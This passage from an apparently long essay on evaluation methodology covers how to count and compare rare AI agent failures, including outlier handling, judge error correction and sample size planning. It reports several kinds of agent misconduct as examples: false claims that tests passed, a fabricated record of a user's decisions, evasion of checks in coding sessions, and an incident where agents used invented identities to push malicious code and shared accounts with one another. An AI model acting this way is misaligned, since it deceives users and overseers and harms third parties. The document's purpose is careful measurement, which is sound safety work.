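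They also recommend rank tests, which use only the order of the counts. Across all pairs of one session from each setting, B's session has more false reports in 13.5%, A's has more in 12.75%, and the rest are ties. The Mann-Whitney test, a standard rank test, gives a p-value of about 0.95. It is valid here, but the result would be the same if the extreme session had two false reports instead of 28. Like Fisher's test, it compares how often sessions fail and gives almost no information about how badly they fail.

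### Frequent fallers

Extreme sessions have a parallel in fall-prevention trials, where one participant can have far more falls than the others. *Balance Right in Multiple Sclerosis (BRiMS)* describes a small trial of a fall-prevention program for people with multiple sclerosis. Over 27 weeks, participants each reported between 0 and 459 falls, and the researchers checked the reports by telephone. One person had more than half of the falls in the usual-care group. The researchers classified this person as an outlier and excluded them from the analysis, which still included 715 falls.

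Without that participant, the observed rates were 38.1 falls per person per year with the program and 39.1 with usual care, a ratio of 0.97 with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 2.22. Including the participant would have at least roughly doubled the usual-care rate, so the program would have appeared to cut falls by about half. The exclusion made the program look less effective, so it is hard to suspect the researchers of seeking a favorable result. But the falls were apparently real, and a trial this small could not show whether the program helps people who fall that often.

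Aeberhard, Cantoni and Heritier (2014), in *Robust inference in the negative binomial regression model*, developed an alternative and applied it to falls data. The method keeps frequent fallers in the analysis but limits their influence on a negative binomial model. *Robust estimators for generalized linear models with a dispersion parameter* (2017) explains that such methods are needed because the usual maximum likelihood fit is extremely sensitive to unexpectedly large counts.

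The general approach resembles Huber's estimator. *Disease Mapping via Negative Binomial Regression M-quantiles* (2013) describes it for count models. For each observation, the method calculates a residual, which is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the model's predicted standard deviation. It limits the residual to a fixed range before using it to estimate the rates, and adds a correction so that the estimates are still right when the data contain no outliers. Some versions, called redescending, reduce the influence of very large residuals toward zero.

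Whether a session counts as extreme in such a model depends on k, the parameter for variation between sessions. B's extreme session itself raises the estimate of k to 17. With that k and a mean of 1.5, the session has a residual of about 4.2. Leaving the session out of the estimates gives a k of 0 and a mean of 0.105, and its residual is then about 86. If the limit on residuals is 1.5, the session keeps about 36% of its influence in the first case and under 2% in the second. *Disease Mapping* therefore also estimates the spread by a robust method.

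The 2017 paper on robust estimators instead fits the model by maximum likelihood to a subsample free of large outliers. When there are no outliers, this subsample grows to include nearly all the data as the sample gets larger, so the method loses no precision in very large samples, but that advantage matters little with 20 sessions. P-values from the standard tests become questionable in small samples, according to *Saddlepoint tests for accurate and robust inference on overdispersed count data* (2017), which adapts three newer tests to the negative binomial.

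### Models that reject extreme counts

A Bayesian model can reduce the influence of an extreme session without a cutoff. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) compares several models in which a session's expected count is λη. The rate λ is predicted from the setting and other known factors, and η is a multiplier specific to that session. The models differ in the distribution of η.

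In the negative binomial model, η follows a gamma distribution, which makes very large multipliers extremely improbable. One session with an enormous count therefore raises the estimate of λ, which applies to every session in the setting. The log-t model has a much heavier tail because the logarithm of η follows Student's t distribution, so a huge multiplier is unusual but plausible. A large η for that one session can then account for its count without a higher λ. As the count grows toward infinity, the estimates approach those the model would give without the session. Pia and Vanhatalo proved this for the log-t model, extending an earlier proof for the rescaled beta distribution. The Poisson and negative binomial models do not have this property.

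They also tested finite outliers by adding one increasingly extreme observation to simulations with 10 or 100 ordinary observations and measuring how far the estimates moved. The negative binomial was fairly robust to counts that were too low but sensitive to counts that were too high. The log-t model rejected high counts most completely. The rescaled beta model was less dependable, and its 80% intervals contained the true values much less often when the outlier was added to 100 ordinary observations than when it was added to 10.

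The mathematical guarantee holds only if the number of ordinary sessions with at least one event, plus one, is at least the number of outliers plus the number of regression coefficients. The shared example meets this condition because it has five ordinary sessions with events, one extreme session and two coefficients (a baseline and an effect of the setting). A study whose failures all come from one extreme session does not meet it, and such studies are quite likely when failures are rare.

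These models also do not protect against errors in the explanatory variables. Pia and Vanhatalo analyzed 9,009 observations of polar bears in the Kara Sea. In one of them, observers counted three bears at a place where a faulty satellite measurement showed no ice. The models predicted about six times as many bears at the highest ice concentration as at the lowest without that observation, but only four times as many with it. A heavy-tailed η did not solve the problem because a count of three was not extreme. The researchers had to add a separate component for observations whose explanatory variables might be wrong. A similar error could occur in an AI evaluation if a log recorded the wrong number of turns for a session.

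### Rare but massive failures

The main objection to all these methods is that they estimate something other than the average number of failures. Suppose one setting produces 50 false reports in one session out of 100 and none in the others, and another produces one false report in one session out of 20. The first averages 0.5 false reports per session and the second 0.05. Capping each session at 3 false reports changes these rates to 0.03 and 0.05, which reverses the ranking. Over 100,000 sessions, the first setting, which now looks safer, would produce about 50,000 false reports and the second about 5,000.

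With more sessions, the capped rates would approach 0.03 and 0.05, and the evaluator would become more confident in the wrong ranking. Rejecting extreme sessions outright is even worse, since the estimated failure rate under the first setting could then be close to zero.

Supporters of capping reply, like those who count affected sessions, that the evaluator can report the omitted part separately. Here, the omitted part is the excess of each count above the cap, so the pooled rate equals the capped rate plus the average excess. With a cap of 3, this is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5 for setting B and 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 for setting A.

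This reply is convincing only if the evaluator sets the rule before seeing the results. The plan should state the cap, apply it to both settings and name the comparison that will decide the main question. A cap can come from earlier sessions of a similar agent or from a judgment about harm. For example, if the false reports in a session usually repeat one claim, a fourth may do little more harm to a user who has already received three. That reasoning fails if each report concerns a separate piece of work. The uncapped rate should then be the main result, even though it will take many more sessions to measure.

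## Whether an extreme session is a measurement fault or a real failure

Evaluators who count every event are often thinking of a real failure, such as an agent that told its user 28 times that the tests had passed. Those who limit extreme sessions are often thinking of a measurement fault, such as a judge that misread a log or a tool that broke. Both are right about the case they have in mind, because a failure rate should include real failures and exclude measurement faults.

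The evaluator has to read the transcript to tell whether an extreme session is a measurement fault or a real failure. The count is 28 in either case, so no formula based only on counts can distinguish them, including the outlier rules described earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analyzes its own transcripts partly because they can show why an agent failed as well as how often.

In the shared example, the rate ratio depends on what the evaluator finds in setting B's extreme session:

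| Finding | Treatment | Rate ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|
| The judge mislabeled all 28 turns | Keep the session and count 0 events | 0.67 |
| A broken tool caused the false reports | Exclude the session | 0.70 |
| The agent repeated one claim 28 times | Count 1 event, if the plan counts distinct claims | 1.0 |
| The agent made 28 separate false reports | Count 28 events | 10 |

### What to check, and in what order

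The evaluator should first check that the transcript shows the behavior, by finding the claim in each of the 28 turns that the tests passed and searching the log for a test run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript, and recommends making the judge cite the relevant lines so that a person can verify each flag. One misreading can produce many flags. For example, a judge that doesn't recognize the command the agent used to run its tests will label every honest report in the session as false.

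If the behavior did occur, the next check is whether one mistake produced many events. AISI found an extreme example in 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. One model called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt, mostly to repeat that it could not comply. In about 30% of its attempts, the transcript ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of this refusal. The test didn't limit submissions, so the number of refusals depended largely on how long an attempt could run, as with the loops described earlier.

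Giving the judge one message at a time can make double counting more likely. AISI got more reliable labels this way than by giving the judge whole transcripts, but a judge given only one message cannot detect that the agent made the same claim earlier. An evaluator can label messages one at a time for accuracy and then group the flagged ones by the claim they repeat.

The third check is whether the tools or the environment broke. Dubois and colleagues advise settling this before drawing conclusions about the model, and list typical signs such as missing commands, timeouts and cut-off tool outputs. However, a broken tool does not always excuse the agent. In one session in Transluce's study of real coding work, the agent used a tool to ask the user 16 questions about a project, and the tool returned an empty answer each time. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file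 as settled. Deleting the session because of the faulty tool would have hidden a real fabrication.

Excluding broken sessions can also bias a comparison if one setting loses more of them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) excluded runs with environment errors and reported how many of the 80 runs remained for each model. Llama-4-Maverick had 74 runs left and broke the rules in 12 of them (16.2%), while GPT-5.5 had all 80 and broke the rules in 21.2%. If all six excluded Llama runs had been violations, its rate would have been 22.5%, higher than GPT-5.5's. That is unlikely, but readers can work it out only because the paper gives the number of remaining runs.

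Finally, the evaluator can rerun the same task under both settings, say 20 times each. If the agent makes a long string of false reports in 10 of the runs under B and none under A, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0004, which is strong evidence that the setting matters on this task. If the problem appears about equally often under both, the task is the more likely cause.

If the problem never returns, the original session could still be a real failure, because 20 reruns can easily miss a rare one. The evaluator should keep the reruns out of the main failure rate, since adding 40 sessions on a task chosen for its failures would inflate that rate.

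### A real extreme case

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes extreme behavior that was real, though partly due to a fault in the test. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

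AISI counted 19 such actions but stressed that they were "not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Fisher's test on the affected runs gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this overstates the evidence for a difference between the models because the runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

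The environment was partly at fault. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt made it seem to the agent that the challenge could not be solved within the intended scope. But the agent acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the behavior was not just an artifact of the error. An evaluator could reasonably exclude the misconfigured runs from a rate meant to describe well-specified tasks.

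### Judge errors when failures are rare

A judge that is accurate enough to measure common failures can greatly overestimate the rate of rare ones. Suppose 0.5% of sessions fail, and the judge detects every failure but wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it correctly flags the 50 failures and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,950 clean sessions. About two in three flags are false, and the apparent failure rate is about 1.5% instead of 0.5%.

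An error rate of 1% is not unusually high for a judge. Dubois and colleagues validated a judge for refusals on 400 samples, and it chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. Using several judges helps but leaves some doubtful cases. Li, Fung and colleagues scored runs with a panel of four judges, which split two against two on 3.5% of them. Doubtful cases at this rate matter little when a model breaks the rules in 30% of runs, but they would matter a great deal if it did so in 0.5%.

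False flags can hide a real difference between settings. If the true rates are 0.5% and 1%, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions will report 1.5% and 2.0%, so the ratio appears to be 1.33 instead of 2. False flags can also create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% in both settings, but high reasoning effort produces longer transcripts and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones instead of 1%. The apparent rates are then 1.5% and 2.5%.

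In the shared example, the isolated events are as suspect as the extreme session. A judge that wrongly flags 0.3% of turns would produce about three false flags in 1,000 turns, which is setting A's total. Independent errors at that rate would almost never produce 28 flags in one session. If the 28 flags are false, they must share a cause, and someone reading the session can probably find it quickly.

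Judges also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, found that one judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It concludes that a near-zero flagged rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. A weak judge also makes extreme sessions seem to make up a larger share of failing sessions than they do. If it has an independent 20% chance of catching each false report, it will flag 20% of sessions with one false report and 99.8% of sessions with 28.

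### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. Let θ be the true share of sessions that fail and p the share that the judge flags. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of failed sessions it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of clean sessions it leaves unflagged. The flagged sessions are a mixture of true and false positives:

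p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.01495, Sp is 0.99 and Se is 1, so θ = 0.00495/0.99, or 0.5%, which is correct.

The correction works here because the judge's error rates are known exactly. In practice, the evaluator must estimate them from sessions that people have labeled. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of 200 clean sessions, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, but the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate could then range from −2.2% to 1.4%. The formula subtracts the false-positive rate from a flagged share of similar size, so a small error in either causes a large relative error in the result. The evaluator would need about 38,000 labeled clean sessions to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

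*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items AI systems recommended were really in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative, which is impossible for a true rate. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

Correcting a flagged rate for the judge's errors can produce a negative estimate, which some evaluators replace with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a judge that made 3 errors on 94 negative cases, so any flagged share below 3.2% becomes a corrected rate of zero. This matters little when the behavior is common, but for rare failures it could turn both settings' rates into zero and leave nothing to compare. The paper's method for calculating uncertainty is more useful here because it resamples both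 the data and the judge's measured error rates.

A weak judge adds to the instability. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², where J is the denominator, Se + Sp − 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.99 has a J of 0.19, which multiplies the variance by about 28. According to the same paper, measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to two models will bias the comparison if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them. In the catalog study, the judge's error was 2.3% on one catalog and 21.8% on another.

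Checking the flags by hand is usually better for rare failures. The example has only about 150 flags among 10,000 sessions, and reading the flagged sessions removes nearly all the false positives. It doesn't find failures that the judge missed, so the evaluator should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. Sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because 1,000 randomly chosen sessions would contain only about five failures. METR (2025) released a labeled collection of 10,919 agent transcripts partly because researchers had few verified public examples for testing their judges.

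### Transluce's study of coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce put much of its effort into removing false positives. It looked for overselling, its term for false claims of success, and for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written instructions. The researchers tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases the judge rated severe, and revised the wording. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenge each severe verdict by writing the strongest case that the behavior was absent and then deciding whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

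The second model could overturn a false severe verdict but could not add a failure the judge had missed. The judge also had to treat unclear evidence as not severe. The published rates of severe cases are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The 8,600 sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and from Transluce's own work.

| Behavior | Open-source developers, severe | Open-source developers, all cases | Transluce, severe | Transluce, all cases |
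|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

The near-zero rates suggest that the judge rarely flags clean sessions by mistake. If it had wrongly rated 1% of clean sessions as severe, it would have flagged about 36 of Transluce's 3,627 sessions for overselling, but it flagged only a handful. False flags are therefore unlikely to explain the 1.8% rate among open-source developers, unless the judge made far more mistakes on their sessions.

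One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Without them, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. This resembles the effect of an extreme session, except that the cases come from one person's many sessions. Transluce suggests that this user's explicit rules about code review gave the agent more rules to break. Many other sessions had no checks to evade. The cases were real, but the rate among sessions with a check would describe the agents better than the rate among all sessions.

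Transluce also gives rates by model but calls comparisons between them unreliable, because developers used different models for different tasks. Opus 4.7 oversold its work in 17.4% of 46 sessions, and Opus 4.6 did so in 34.5% of 3,741. The Wilson interval for Opus 4.7 runs from about 9% to 31%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But Opus 4.7 may have had easier tasks, and more sessions of the same kind would not correct for that. Transluce says a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

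### Uneven judges and drift between batches

Even when the tasks are the same, the judge and the timing of the runs can create a difference in measured failure rates. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) measured how often versions of a model with different additional training chose murder or exfiltration (taking information out without permission) in simulated scenarios. A validation check showed that an earlier judge, GPT-4.1, had flagged murder about twice as often as it should have.

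A judge that doubled every rate would leave the ratio between two versions' rates unchanged. GPT-4.1's errors as a judge were uneven across versions, so they could change the ratio and perhaps the ranking. De la Fuente and Conmy switched to another judge for all the murder rates they reported.

They also found that results drifted between batches (groups of runs made at different times). In one comparison, two versions differed by 0.083 when measured separately but by only 0.002 when measured together. The original model, which had no additional training, scored from about 0.40 to 0.46 depending on the batch. Some of this variation may be sampling noise, but an evaluator who ran setting A one week and setting B the next could mistake drift between batches for an effect of the setting.

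The remedy is to run both settings together, ideally alternating between them. When de la Fuente and Conmy could not do this, they ran the original model again in each new batch and combined batches only if that model's results agreed with earlier ones. They also did not report a rate if any call to the judge failed. This is sensible for rare failures because the most extreme sessions could disappear from the count if a judge cannot process very long transcripts and the software records a missing verdict as "no failure".

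### Setting the exclusion rules in advance

These cases support fixing the exclusion criteria before running the sessions, applying them without knowing which setting each session came from, and publishing the results with and without any excluded sessions.

The criteria should describe a fault rather than a high count. For example, a plan might exclude a session if the test command stopped working before the first false report, and merge reports that repeat the same claim about the same code. The plan should also specify whether to rerun excluded sessions. "Exclude sessions with implausibly many failures" is a poor criterion because it would remove real failures when a session has many of them.

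The evaluator should apply the same checks to ordinary sessions. If only the extreme session is checked for faults, only setting B can have events removed from its count. METR's reward hacking counts had a similar weakness, because METR checked some groups of tasks more closely than others. It is better to give reviewers all the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest, in random order and with the setting labels removed.

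Dubois and colleagues add that reviewers should ideally not know the judge's verdict or the result the researcher expects. In the catalog study, the labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the human labels toward it. Hiding the setting is harder, because reviewers may recognize high reasoning effort from the length of the reasoning. The evaluator can show reviewers only the agent's claims and the tool outputs, which are enough to decide whether a test ran.

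AISI recommends publishing the results of these checks alongside the main findings. For the shared example, the evaluator would report a rate ratio of 10 with the extreme session and 0.70 without it. The evaluator would also give the reason for any exclusion and the number of sessions excluded from each setting. The permutation test gives p = 0.81 with the session, and Fisher's test on the remaining 39 sessions gives p = 1. Neither test shows a difference between the settings, so the evaluator can report that even if reviewers still disagree about the 28 false reports.

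## How many sessions are needed before two rates can be called different

If an evaluator runs 20 sessions and finds no false reports, the true share of sessions with false reports could still be as high as 13.9%. At that share, 20 sessions in a row would have no false reports 5% of the time.

If a share p of sessions is affected, the probability that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the share is therefore about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 20 sessions the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high, and for 100 sessions it gives 3%, which is almost exact. The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on the high side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 of 20 extends to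 16.8%.

The rule also gives the number of clean sessions needed to support a safety claim. It takes about 300 clean sessions to show that the share is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Kaur applies the same bound to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a harm rate of 0.57%.

Clean results are even less useful for telling two low rates apart. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 requests 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass them 77% of the time, so a clean result barely changes the odds between the two.

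### The smallest significant differences

Suppose setting A has 3 affected sessions out of 20, as in the shared example. Setting B then needs at least 10 out of 20 for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05 (10 gives 0.041 and 9 gives 0.082). A study this small also exaggerates any difference it finds. If B's true share were 30%, the difference from A would be significant only if B's observed share were at least 50%, which is 20 percentage points above the true share.

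When failures are very rare and both settings have the same number of sessions, each affected session is equally likely to fall under A or B if the true shares are equal. Five affected sessions under B and none under A would then give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, and six to none would give 0.031. So the smallest significant split is six to none. (With fewer than 25 sessions per setting, five to none is just enough.)

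| Affected sessions in A | Needed in B | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 23 | 2.3 |

These thresholds are the same for 1,000 sessions per setting as for 100,000, but a comparison can fall short of them when the true rates differ. Even if A never fails, B must have an expected count of 7.9 affected sessions for an 80% chance of reaching the threshold of six. That takes 790 sessions per setting if B's true share of affected sessions is 1%, and 7,900 if it is 0.1%.

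### Sample size for two affected shares

Evaluators usually plan for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With n sessions per setting, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}. The result is significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring this and solving for n gives

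n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table gives the sessions needed in each setting.

| Lower share | Rise of half | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 200 | 60 |
| 1% | 7,700 | 2,300 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 78,000 | 23,500 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 785,000 | 235,000 | 78,000 |

Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 sessions per setting, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Published tests are often much smaller. Kaur calculated the chance that each of eight safety test sets would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It ranged from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. By this formula, detecting that fall takes 4,670 prompts per model. Half of the sets were large enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

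Far fewer sessions are enough for common behaviors. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared ways of arranging the instruction file that a coding agent reads, with 50 runs for each. Its power analysis gave at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point change in how often the agent followed an instruction. Each run produced about ten functions to score. If 1% of sessions had a failure in one setting and 2% in another, 50 runs of each would produce, on average, 0.5 sessions with a failure in the first and 1 in the second.

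For rare failures, it is easier to plan by the number of affected sessions. The logarithm of a rare rate has a variance of about 1/e, where e is the expected number of affected sessions. If R is the ratio of the two rates, ln R must be 2.80 times √(1/e₁ + 1/e₂). Since e₂ = R·e₁, this gives

e₁ = 7.85 × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

Detecting a doubling therefore requires about 25 affected sessions in one setting and 49 in the other, and detecting a 50% increase requires about 80 and 119. These figures are slightly higher than the table implies because this formula compares the logarithms of the rates, not the rates themselves. The required number of affected sessions does not depend on how low the rates are, but at lower rates the evaluator must run more sessions to find that many.

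If the budget is fixed, the evaluator can instead calculate the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing such agents, calls this the experiment's resolution. A study with 200 sessions per setting can reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 6%, and one with 1,000 can detect a rise from 1% to about 2.7%. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point difference in scores. A 3-point rise would quadruple a 1% failure rate. With 1,000 sessions per setting, a study would miss a doubling from 1% to 2% more than half the time.

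### Allowing for overdispersion

Those formulas apply to yes-or-no scores. An evaluator who counts every event must also allow for sessions that differ in how prone they are to failure. For negative binomial counts, the number of sessions needed in each setting is

n = 7.85 × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 2k) / (ln R)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average events per session, R is their ratio, and k is the same overdispersion parameter as before. Again, ln R must be 2.80 standard errors, now calculated from the negative binomial model. Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, derive an equivalent formula, although their k is the inverse of the k used here. *Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates*, a paper on flare-ups of lung disease, uses the same form and notes that it assumes equal overdispersion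 in both groups. If overdispersion differs between the two settings, k₁ + k₂ replaces 2k.

The table gives the formula's results for averages of 0.15 and 0.30 events per session. The last column shows how many sessions an evaluator would need under the same statistical model to compare the share of sessions with at least one event instead.

| k | Sessions per setting, counting events | Sessions per setting, counting affected sessions |
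|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 170 |
| 5 | 327 | 480 |
| 20 | 817 | 1,740 |

Comparing event counts takes fewer sessions here than comparing the shares of sessions affected. When k is 20, doubling the average number of events raises the affected share only from 6.7% to 9.3%, because most of the extra events occur in sessions that would have failed anyway. But this advantage depends on the statistical model. If a setting doubled the affected share from 6.7% to 13.4% without changing the severity of affected sessions, comparing shares would take only about 310 sessions.

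Ignoring overdispersion can leave a study far too small. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* describes a trial planned for at least 222 patients, assuming Poisson counts. The researchers later estimated k at 0.94 and calculated that the trial would have needed 564 patients if k was 0.9 and 600 if it was 1.0.

The estimate of k for setting B was 17, with an interval from about 7 to more than 100. Suppose the true averages were 0.15 and 1.5, as in the shared example, and k was the same in both settings. Detecting this tenfold difference would take about 32 sessions per setting if k were 7, 61 if it were 17, and 307 if it were 100. These figures may be too low, because the formula relies on a large-sample approximation that works poorly when most of the events occur in a few sessions.

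### Longer sessions

Making each session longer can reduce the number of sessions needed, but only up to a point. Ten times as many turns would give about ten times as many events, so 1/m₁ and 1/m₂ would shrink to about a tenth of their size, but the 2k term would not change.

| k | Sessions of 50 turns | Sessions of 500 turns | Minimum at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 16 | – |
| 5 | 327 | 180 | 163 |
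| 20 | 817 | 670 | 653 |

With no overdispersion, 16 long sessions provide as much information as 163 short ones, and the total number of turns is about the same. When k is 20, the evaluator needs 670 long sessions, which take more than eight times as many turns as short sessions would. Adding sessions is then a much better use of the budget than lengthening them.

Cundill and Alexander give an extreme example from planning a hookworm vaccine trial. They expected an average of 71.4 parasite eggs per slide without the vaccine and 50 with it, and a k of about 3. For 90% power, they needed 505 people per group. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution, they would have needed only three by the same formula. Almost the entire sample was needed because egg counts differ between people, so counting more eggs from each person would hardly have helped.

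The argument assumes that k stays the same as sessions get longer. That is reasonable if something fixed at the start, such as the task, makes a session prone to failure. If an agent drifts in and out of a failure-prone state, a long session averages over several such periods and k falls. Longer sessions may also be necessary because some failures appear only late.

### More tasks or more attempts

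The same choice arises between trying new tasks and repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues divide the variance of an average score into two parts. If an evaluator runs n tasks T times each, the variance is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at one task. With a fixed number of runs, nT does not change, so only the first part depends on how the evaluator divides them. It is smallest when n is as large as possible. In their example, σ_b² is five times σ_w² and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, 400 tasks run once each would reduce it by a further 47%.

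Rare failures may depend less on the task than benchmark scores do. If every task carried the same 1% risk, σ_b² would be zero and a repeat would be as informative as a new task. But when each task is repeated many times, even a weak dependence can substantially increase the number of sessions needed. Suppose an evaluator needs 2,300 independent sessions per setting and runs ten attempts per task, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the evaluator actually needs about 4,400 sessions per setting. Some failures also depend heavily on the task, such as o3's reward hacking, which occurred in every run of one RE-Bench task.

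Repeating tasks is more useful once no new tasks are available, but the benefit has a limit. In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, because the questions are still a sample.

### Running both settings on the same tasks

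An evaluator can often reduce the sample by giving both settings the same tasks and using McNemar's test. The test ignores tasks that fail under both settings or neither, because they don't show which setting is worse. If the settings are equally prone to failure, each remaining task is equally likely to have failed under either one. The p-value therefore comes from the same coin-toss calculation as before, and six to none is again the smallest significant split.

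If d is the share of tasks on which the settings disagree, the number of tasks needed is

n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the failure rates are 1% under setting A and 2% under setting B. Running both settings on the same tasks can reduce the number of sessions needed to tell these rates apart, by an amount that depends on how often both settings fail on the same task.

| A's failures that B shares | Tasks on which the settings disagree | Tasks needed |
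|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2,350 |
| Half | 2% | 1,560 |
| All | 1% | 780 |

Pairing can cut the sample by two-thirds or save nothing. It helps most when failures depend on the task rather than on chance.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version of the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. In a typical case, the model answers half the questions correctly and the two versions disagree on 10% of them. The variance of the difference is then a fifth of what it would be if each version answered different questions, so each version needs to answer only a fifth as many.

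One change Kübler and colleagues tested was storing part of the model's working memory in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across 25,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.000017. On a larger Llama model, the loss was 0.29 points across 20,282 questions. They count this loss as detected, but the evidence is much weaker. The one-sided p-value was 0.025 when they pooled all the questions. They also ran two other tests and flagged a model if any of the three p-values fell below 0.05, which makes false alarms more likely.

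In that case, the versions disagreed on about 850 questions, with a net loss of about 59. The number of tasks needed to detect a drop of a given size depends on how often the settings disagree, so a pilot should measure that too.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions whose results rarely change. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the disagreements in two later comparisons. This approach is harder to use with rare failures, because a task with a 1% chance of failure will usually show none in ten runs, and the evaluator would discard many tasks that can fail. The failure rate on the remaining tasks would also no longer describe ordinary use.

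Giving two settings the same tasks doesn't remove the randomness within each run. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical command, the model's result changed on 1.3% of the questions, although its overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. They had set the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's answers repeatable, but small rounding differences build up during the computation.

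*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks. Each configuration ran ten times, and the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Lowering the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce this variation, and it could change the solve rate itself. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent fails at its normal temperature should therefore test it at that temperature and accept any extra noise.

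### Comparing several settings

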